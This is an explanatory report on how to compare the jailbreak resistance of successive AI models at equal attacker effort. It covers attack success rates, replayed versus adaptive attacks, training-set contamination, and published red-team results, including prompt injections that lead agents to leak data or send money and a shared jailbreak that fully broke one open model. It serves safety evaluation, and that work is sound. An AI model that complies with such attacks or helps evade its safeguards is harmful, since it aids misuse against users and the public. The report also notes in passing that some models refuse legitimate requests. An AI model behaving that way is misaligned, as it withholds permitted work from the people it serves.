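# Comparing the jailbreak resistance of successive AI models at equal attacker effort

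## What a jailbreak test measures, and what counts as attacker effort

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and the requests they refuse include help with biological weapons and writing malware. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test for jailbreaks, and developers often report that a new model resists them better than its predecessor.

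The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has evaluated leading models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests on a given model. Comparing two releases therefore mostly means comparing the effort needed to jailbreak them. If an attacker gets the same time, money and number of tries against the older model (the predecessor) and the newer one (the successor), the comparison should show how much less the attacker achieves against the successor. Alternatively, it should show how much more time, money or tries the attacker needs to achieve the same result.

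### How a test runs

A jailbreak test starts from a list of plainly worded harmful requests, such as one for help building a phishing website. An attack then changes each request, for instance by rewording it, encoding it or adding text to it, or changes the settings under which the model answers. The target model responds, and a judge (a person, a simple program or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreak tests in roughly these terms. It also separates direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another model.

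Testers choose a static attack in advance and run it unchanged on every model. In an adaptive attack, a human or automated attacker revises the attack in response to the particular model or defence.

Judges make mistakes, and they make them more often on some models than on others. People also disagree about what should count as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

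The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). For $n$ requests, let $S_i$ equal 1 if the judge counts request $i$ as broken and 0 if not. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i$$

so an ASR of 40% on a list of 200 requests means that the attack broke 80 of them. Despite the name, this is a share of requests and not of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and a good deal depends on how many tries stand behind each $S_i$. Their example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One attack searches for a string to append to the request; its score of 31% rested on a single response per request. The other samples the model's answer again and again under different settings; its score of 89% rested on the best of 392 responses per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on any one response has a 98% chance of at least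 one success in 392. Much of the gap between 31% and 89% may come from the counting, and a comparison of two models could go wrong in the same way.

To avoid this, some testers report ASR@N, the share of requests for which an attack succeeds at least once within N attempts. But a success still counts the same whether it took one query or the attacker's whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, so a model that fails on the first query gets the same score as one that fails only on the last.

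Some of the more detailed figures on repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection, a related attack. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, and succeeds if the agent follows them against its user. The user is therefore the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Results for one kind of attack are not evidence about the other, but some developers publish prompt injection rates by number of attempts, and these show how much that number matters. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test in which an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts,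 and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

### The model and the safeguards around it

Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards around the model. Anthropic describes these safeguards as including safety classifiers, which are AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses, along with access controls and offline monitoring. A release can change the model, the safeguards, or both. A jailbreak test measures the resistance of whichever combination of model and safeguards the tester had switched on.

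This matters because the same model can be released under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model, and Fable carries the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Safeguards can also change without a change of name. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned from a suspension at the start of July 2026, it had a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls on the model.

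Even a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before each conversation, can reverse a comparison. Anthropic sent plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, to Fable 5.1 and to Opus 5, the release before it. Through the programming interface without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse, giving harmless responses 94.67% of the time compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. In the consumer app, with its system prompt, Fable 5.1 did better, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%.

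Fallback to an older model also complicates the measurement. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test above, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that the attacker sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate of 9.26% fairly describes the product that users get, but it is nearly useless as a measure of Fable 5.1 because Opus 4.8 answered almost all the requests.

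### What an attacker spends

An attack budget is the limit on how much effort the attacker may use before the test stops. The easiest unit to count is the attempt or, more precisely, the target call, which is one response from the target model. These budgets vary widely even within one document. Anthropic allowed 10 attempts per scenario in a browser test of prompt injection and 200 in the coding test. It allowed 400 calls in a jailbreak test on cyberattack tasks, where the automated attacker could also see when the safeguards blocked it and rewind the conversation to try another route. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that using the same request list and judge does not equalize resources, because many evaluations leave each attack at its original search settings.

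Counting only target calls leaves out the attacker's own computation. Many automated attacks use a second language model to write prompts and a third to score the replies. One can include this work by adding up the arithmetic operations of every model involved, but *Fair ASR* objects that such a sum combines resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders generally cannot learn the figure for a closed model. Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a rougher substitute. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses them, plotting ASR against mean tokens per query.

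Attempts also differ in quality. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* and found that more capable models are better attackers. A tester who uses a more capable attacker model on the newer release has therefore raised the effort, even if the number of calls stays at 200.

Time is the natural unit of effort for human attackers. UK AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours to break the later one. But the expert used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system and had to develop a new technique for the later one. The 10 minutes don't include the hours already spent discovering the known weakness. Prior knowledge is therefore a form of effort too, although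 someone else has often done the work. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the labour and skill needed to turn it into a working attack.

If testers don't find the jailbreak they are looking for, the hours they spent are only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

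Evaluators can express several kinds of attacker effort in a single unit, money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI put the cost of a reliable jailbreak at $24 in Grok 4.5's weakest domain, and found none below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines this cost as the expected spending before an attacker finds a technique that works on at least a chosen fraction of a domain's requests. The calculation assumes that the attacker works through a ready-made pool of candidate techniques and pays the model's list price for queries.

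The attacker's access also matters. UK AISI observes that if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, an attacker can remove its trained refusals with little effort and disable any monitoring around it. Permission to train the model further through the developer's own service can open other weaknesses. Access to the test matters too. In the coding test, the attacker trained on the same scenarios that the test then used, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack.

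### Three readings of a falling success rate

In a hypothetical case, a tester has collected attacks over a model's life, and they succeed on 40% of a list of harmful requests. The developer releases a successor, and the tester replays the attacks on it with the same requests, judge and number of tries. They now succeed on 2% of the requests.

The developer would like to conclude that the new model is harder for any attacker to jailbreak, including one who starts over with different methods and the same budget. This may well be true. Training the model to respond to the substance of a request, whatever its wording, would probably produce a fall like this.

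But the model may only have learned to refuse these attacks. Developers look for jailbreaks and patch them, as they did with the July classifier for Fable 5. The classifier blocks 99% of attempts that use one technique, but this is very little evidence of how well it would block the next technique. The choice of test attacks can hide this problem. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, warns that widely publicized jailbreak styles tend to dominate test collections, which risks overfitting to familiar patterns and misleading estimates of robustness.

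The attacks may also have been built for the old model and not suit the new one, even if nobody fixed anything. An attack refined against the predecessor may depend on quirks that different training happens to remove, while the successor has quirks of its own that no one has yet looked for. In the vocabulary of Chouldechova and colleagues, the 40% comes from a direct attack and the 2% from a transfer attack, so the two figures measure different things. The effect is visible in the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections from its public competitions. Models that served as targets in the competitions typically do worse on the benchmark than models that did not, because the competitors often tailored their attacks to the targets. Anthropic dropped some older models from its reported results because including them would have overstated the newer models' advantage.

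All three readings predict the 2%. To see why the figure cannot separate them, let $A_0$ be the replayed set of attacks, and let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be every attack that someone could devise and carry out within a budget $B$ large enough to include $A_0$. For any model $M$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M,A_0)\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\mathrm{ASR}(M,A)$$

The developer's conclusion is about the right-hand side, but the tester measured the left-hand side. The tester has learned that a capable attacker can break at least 40% of the requests on the old model and at least 2% on the new one. The best attack at that budget could break 3% of the requests on the new model or 90%, and either would be consistent with the test result. Running more requests would tighten the error bars around the 2% but would not help determine the best attack's success rate.

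The fall still has some value, because an attacker who can only copy prompts from the internet has little beyond $A_0$ to work with. The new model is harder for that attacker to break, whichever reading is right.

0DIN, a vendor of AI security testing, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the testing was complete. The decline may reflect real progress in hardening, as 0DIN interpreted it, but patches against the catalogued techniques, or a catalogue that suited the older models best, would produce the same decline.

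Anthropic's coding tests show that a model with a low attack success rate can still be vulnerable to a better attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. It succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.68% against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and gave it the same 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The success rates rose to 19.47% and 90.93%. Both attackers made the same number of calls to the target model, and all the extra effort went into training the stronger one. The ranking of models also changed. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker (2.68% to 9.26%) but much weaker against the second (90.93% to 56.87%), although fallback to Opus 4.8 complicates that comparison. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress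 test, more permissive than anything it expects in the real world.

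## Tests that replay a fixed set of attacks on each new model

The easiest way to compare two releases is to run the same list of attacks on both. Testers can take the attacks from automated attackers, public competitions, jailbreaks that people post online, or professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They remove duplicates, freeze the list and send every attack to each model, and the same judge scores all the replies. The attacks only have to be written once. After that, each run requires one response per attack plus the judging, so a developer can repeat the test for every release and for unfinished versions in between.

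Replay also allows a clean statistical comparison, because both models are tested on identical prompts. A tester can list the attacks that broke only the predecessor and those that broke only the successor. The second list should worry a developer more. Software engineers use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to check that fixed faults have not returned. AI developers now do the same with jailbreaks.

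OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods before releasing the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these regression tests, along with a new wave of attacks by the company's latest automated attackers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited both kinds of testing to support its statement that Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Regression tests can only show that known vulnerabilities are still fixed, so finding unknown ones requires a new search.

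### OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol

The main result in *Path to Astra* comes from a fixed set of attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, while Sol refused 59%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes how the set was built. OpenAI instructed attacker models, including an automated red-teaming system called GPT-Red, to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It then assembled a fixed set of the resulting prompts, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and ran it on each model with the production safeguards switched off, so the results concern the model alone. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

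| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The cyber row, which OpenAI chose for its announcement, shows the smallest gain. Even there the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra), so chance does not explain the difference. On a separate set of harmless biology requests, Astra avoided needless refusals 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for Sol, so it does not seem to have improved by refusing everything. OpenAI does say that the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

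A more serious possibility is that Astra had been trained on similar attacks. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that automated attackers generate. If the test attacks come from the same attackers, a high score may reflect little more than familiarity with them. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

The percentages in the table combine the two halves, but they still put limits on each. If a model refused a share $r$ of the whole set, then its refusal rate $h$ on the held-out half must satisfy

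$$\max(0,\,2r-1)\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min(1,\,2r)$$

For high-risk biology, this means Astra refused at least 94.6% of the held-out attacks and Sol at most 11.6%. Practice against particular attackers can't explain that gap unless the held-out attacker happened to write very similar prompts. The cyber figures are much less informative. Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out cyber attacks, but Sol's rate could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. Given the biology results, Astra very probably improved on the cyber attacks too, but the cyber totals alone don't establish this.

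### When the older model was the target

Holding out one attacker addresses familiarity with the attacks, but both halves of the set have another bias, because OpenAI told its attackers to break earlier GPT models, which did not include Astra.

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of candidate attacks. A tester runs the pool on the older model, keeps the attacks that worked, and replays them on the newer one. The older model fails on every attack in this set because the tester selected them for that. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, the newer model fails on 10%. The attack success rate drops from 100% to 10% even though the models are equally robust.

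More generally, write $O$ for the event that a candidate attack breaks the older model and $N$ for the event that it breaks the newer one. On a set of attacks chosen because they broke the older model, the newer model's expected success rate is

$$P(N\mid O)=\frac{P(N\cap O)}{P(O)}$$

When attacks that broke an older model are replayed on a newer one, their success rate measures the share of the older model's weaknesses that the newer model still has. It leaves out every attack that breaks only the newer model. If a tester collected attacks against the newer model and replayed them on the older one, the same method would make the older model look more resistant.

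Real sets are rarely this lopsided. An attacker model told to break past models often fails, and a model's replies vary, so an attack that worked once may not work again. This is presumably why Sol could refuse 59% of a cyber set aimed at models like it. The bias still clearly favors the newer model, and OpenAI acknowledges this. It says the two older models' low scores are expected because the attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has mostly fixed the specific prompts that work on Sol and GPT-5.5, and calls the comparison "sort of cheating" because Astra gets to move last. Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts that Astra is more robust than Sol, which most of the other signs in the card also support.

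One remedy would be to run the test in both directions. If OpenAI gave the same attackers the same budget against Astra and replayed the resulting attacks on Sol, the two tests would have opposite biases, and a real gain in resistance should appear in both.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Another approach is to collect attacks from many people against many models and keep the ones that also work on other models. Gray Swan does this for its prompt injection benchmark. The benchmark does not measure jailbreaks, but it illustrates well how a fixed set of attacks behaves over several releases.

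The benchmark builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. For the version in the Claude Opus 5 system card (July 2026), participants tried to make AI agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or send money without permission in 28 scenarios. After removing duplicates, the organisers selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the target models.

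Anthropic reports that, without additional safeguards, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The chance of success in a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The attempts are drawn from a fixed list, so the attacker can't use earlier results to improve later attempts. Newer models do not necessarily do much better on this set. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

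Selecting attacks that transfer between models helps with the problem described in the last section, since an attack that works on several models probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one. But it also discards attacks that work on only one model, which are the ones an attacker studying a single model would look for.

It also does not fully protect the models that the participants attacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both targets, and Anthropic marks their scores as not directly comparable with the rest. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark, but added that the comparison was not fair. That comparison matters most to a customer deciding whether to upgrade. The problem is likely to recur, because participants attack the models that exist at the time, and those are the predecessors in the next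 round of comparisons.

Leaving former targets out of the results, as Anthropic did in September, removes the most obvious unfairness, but a milder form may remain. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a model that nobody attacked in the competition could still have some of the same weaknesses as one that was a target. If Opus 4.8 is more closely related to Sonnet 4.6 than Opus 5 is, this may explain some of Opus 4.8's disadvantage.

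Gray Swan adds attacks to the set as it runs new competitions. By September the set had grown to about 1,800 attacks, and several models have published results on both the earlier and the expanded versions. The results are success rates within 15 attempts.

| Model | July version (1,130 attacks) | September version (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
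| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | 8.5% |

Every model that appears in both columns did worse on the newer version. Opus 5 had not changed, but its score more than doubled. The test conditions had also changed somewhat, because the September tests of Claude models ran with blocking classifiers switched on, which could pass a request to an older model. For Fable 5, though, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded slightly less often on the passed-on requests (1.13%) than on those Fable 5 answered itself (1.43%). The newer attacks are therefore the likelier explanation for the worse results, at least for that model.

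The comparisons between releases are more reliable than the scores themselves. Astra still does much better than Sol, and Fable 5.1 much better than Fable 5. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is its failure rate against the attacks that the organisers had selected by July, not the chance that an attacker with 15 tries succeeds.

Anthropic gives a similar warning in the Opus 5 card, writing that fixed datasets of known attacks can provide "a false sense of security" because a model may resist established patterns but remain open to new ones. It follows the benchmark results with tests it calls adaptive, including the coding test in which a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker later succeeded so often against Opus 5.

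### Training on the test

The longer a developer uses a fixed set of attacks, the more chances those attacks have to influence training. Sometimes this is deliberate, because a developer who finds a working jailbreak has good reason to train against it. After that, the attack is a poor test of anything except whether that training worked.

OpenAI's prompt injection results suggest how large the effect could be. The company uses its GPT-Red approach both to train models and to evaluate them. On the GPT-Red evaluation of instructions hidden in outside material, resistance per query rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where people outside OpenAI wrote the attacks, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The larger improvement on GPT-Red is what one would expect if a model learns most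 about the kind of attacker it trains with, but the two tests also differ in their scenarios and in how they count attempts, which may explain part of the gap.

Leakage can also happen by accident. People publish jailbreaks in papers, code repositories and social media posts, often labelled as jailbreaks. Developers train on text from the web, and a newer model's training data usually includes more recent text, so it may include the test and a discussion of why one should refuse. The older model's data is less likely to include them, which again favours the newer model.

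The clearest example of contamination in OpenAI's card comes from ExploitBench, a hacking test that measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and completed the task with a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI concluded that contamination may have inflated the score, and built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The same precaution would work for jailbreaks if testers compared models only on attacks that nobody had published before the newer model's cutoff. Private test sets also help, and Anthropic says it keeps the environments of its browser test out of training.

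A fixed set of attacks eventually stops being useful for comparing models, because their scores approach the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 100 attempts gave an attacker a 63% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, for which thousands of participants had refined attacks against the models of the day, because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score on an old set could come from general robustness, training on similar attacks or leakage, and rerunning the set won't reveal which.

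### When old attacks still work

OpenAI's tests of Astra with its safeguards on show that a model can resist replayed attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The company replayed historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and continued testing them.

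Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming had an advantage over ordinary attackers, because it had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Still, nothing in the replay results indicated that these jailbreaks existed. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of five models including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, similarly found that the models often stopped fixed template attacks but remained highly susceptible to attacks that pursued a harmful goal in steps over several turns.

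A failure on a fixed set is much more informative than a success. If an old attack works on the new model, the model has at least that weakness, however the tester chose the set, and an attacker needs no more effort than it takes to find and copy the attack. Selection, practice and leakage mostly make a newer model look better than it is, so a bad score in spite of them deserves to be taken seriously.

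Anthropic's browser test is a small example. The current version replays on newer models the attacks that red-teamers developed against Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's September system card, although the July card for Opus 5 had called the test adaptive. Without safeguards against prompt injection, the attacks still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of 110 scenarios. Most of the successes (21 of 29) came when a classifier had passed the session to an older Claude model, so the weakness they exposed in the combined system was mostly in the older models it fell back on.

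A far more serious case comes from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the AI Security Leaderboard. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request they made directly.

Struppek and colleagues then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Pro's predecessor. Without any changes, it succeeded on V4-Pro 100% of the time across the domains tested. They estimated the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes. Two other simple attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

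The success rate of a fixed set of attacks is a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve. Here it is already 100%, so a better attack could save a few minutes but could not break more of the requests. The test does not show whether V4-Pro is harder to jailbreak than V3.2 for someone who starts without the public attack, because Struppek and colleagues report results only for V4-Pro. An attacker who can search social media, however, needs no more than 15 minutes' work to jailbreak V4-Pro.

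It also shows why regression testing is worth doing before a release, even though a pass proves little. Replaying one public jailbreak would have taken DeepSeek almost no effort. When someone finds a vulnerability, a company that serves its model only through its own systems can add a classifier or retrain the model. DeepSeek can do that for its own service and for future versions, but it cannot patch the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

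## Tests in which the attack is adapted to each model

A developer can pass a replay test by blocking the attacks in it. An adaptive test is harder to pass this way, because the attacker tries something else when an old attack fails.

Researchers learned the value of such tests from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Many researchers published defences after showing that existing attacks no longer worked against them. Others then broke these defences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. The title of the 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, refers to a common reason for the failures. The standard attacks relied on the gradient, which measures how a small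 change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Some defences only made the gradient useless, so an attacker who found the right changes in another way could fool the classifier about as easily as before.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that people who test language models have largely overlooked this lesson. They object in particular to reusing fixed lists of old jailbreaks, and to running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence being tested.

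### How an adaptive attack works

An adaptive attack is a search. The attacker sends prompts to the target model, scores the responses by how close they come to the goal, revises the most promising prompts, and repeats the process until one works or the budget runs out. The attacker learns about the particular model from the scores, so the same search can end with quite different prompts on two models.

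Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text should help. They need access to the model's internals, and they are unreliable because text, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the prompts, and training on the scores makes it a better attacker against that target.
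- In their search method, a language model rewrites the best prompts so far, and the program keeps the rewrites that score well.
- Human attackers rely on their own judgement. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

Some of these attackers see only the model's reply, while others also see how confident a detector was that the prompt was an attack. An attacker can use this confidence score to see which failed attempts came close, so 200 attempts with the score are more useful than 200 without it.

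### Twelve defences that had passed earlier tests

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Two of the defences change the prompt so that the model focuses more on the user's task. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the harmful requests when the attacker used reinforcement learning. Three of the four detectors tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

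The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request and checks whether the model still takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and full information about its design also helped, raising the success rate to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with human attackers on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them. But the comparison is between one program and the pooled efforts of hundreds of people, so we can't tell from this which achieves more with the same effort.

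These results show that a defence can have an ASR near zero on a fixed test and still fail almost completely against an adaptive attack, but not how much extra effort the defences required of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that made attacks take ten times as much computation could still show an ASR of 95%. The second attacker also both adapted to the defence and used more computation, so the rise from 1% to 95% combines the effects of both changes. Separating them would require a non-adaptive attack with the same amount of computation.

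According to Nasr and colleagues, training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks did not make them robust to new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier during training did make it meaningfully robust, at least to the kind of attack used in training. So a developer can do more than patch against known attacks, and a test of successive models should be able to detect when one has.

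### Three Claude models against the same methods

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared successive releases more directly, using the open-source attack toolkit HackAgent. The targets were Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, which drew on a list of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the response was harmful.

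Franco used four families of attack. Tree search develops several lines of prompts at once, dropping the weak ones and extending the others. Iterative refinement improves one prompt at a time in response to refusals. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without using any feedback. The last family uses static disguises such as encodings and stock role-play. Franco ran only tree search and persuasion in full on all three models, and calls these results the matched subset.

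| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Matched subset (both together) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), covered only two models and used a more lenient panel of three judges. It reported a success rate of over 11% for the strongest attack against Opus 4.8, which should not be compared with the figures above.

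Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones, but adaptation may not be the main reason the static disguises did badly. Persuasion, which doesn't adapt to the target, did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Even in tree search, about half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1), before the attacker had revised anything. Much of the advantage over static disguises may come from having a capable language model write a new prompt for each request.

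### Whether Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5

Fable 5.1, the newer model, did worse than Fable 5 against both methods, especially persuasion, where successful attacks rose from 33 to 597. If the models alone account for this difference, Anthropic released a successor that is much easier to jailbreak with the cheapest method in the study.

But Franco also changed the model that wrote the attacks, from Qwen3-32B for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to the newer Qwen3.8-27B for Fable 5.1. More capable models tend to be better attackers, so this change may account for some of the increase.

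Franco offers three reasons to think that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole increase. A stronger attacker should help about equally with every method, but the increase was far larger for persuasion. It also shouldn't lower any success rate, but tree search succeeded on 5.49% of child-safety requests against Fable 5.1, down from 10.17% against Fable 5. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

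The first reason is weaker than it looks because tree search can recover from a poor first prompt, while persuasion gets only one prompt, so the attacker's writing skill could easily matter more for persuasion. Franco also says that tree search did equally well against both models on the prompts they answered, but the study's table shows a rise from 9.74% to 12.07%. The child-safety result is good evidence that Fable 5.1 improved on those requests, but it is little evidence about the rest. Attackers of similar size may still differ in ability when one is from a newer generation.

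Like Franco, Anthropic found weaker resistance in its own tests. It reports in its September 2026 system card that Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably weaker than Fable 5 against persuasion, though the 18-fold increase does not reliably measure how much weaker.

Franco could help settle this by sending the same 7,826 persuasive prompts to Fable 5, which would take one call per prompt. The attacker writes these prompts without seeing any response from the target, so they are not tailored to Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 still resisted nearly all of them, the change of attacker could not be the explanation. Tree search would have to be rerun in full, because each prompt depends on earlier responses.

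The models also did not answer equally often. In the matched subset, Opus 4.8 returned a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. When only non-empty responses are counted, tree search had fairly similar success rates of 10.13% against Opus 4.8, 9.74% against Fable 5 and 12.07% against Fable 5.1. The success rates for persuasion still differed, at 3.07% against Opus 4.8, 0.69% against Fable 5 and 9.50% against Fable 5.1.

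Franco infers that Fable 5's apparent strength against tree search is largely a tendency not to engage. That helps explain the model's behavior, but an empty response is useless to an attacker whatever the cause, so the rates over all attempts are the better measure of how much effort a jailbreak takes. The restricted rates also compare different sets of prompts, because each model left different ones unanswered. Fable 5 may, for instance, have answered mostly the milder ones.

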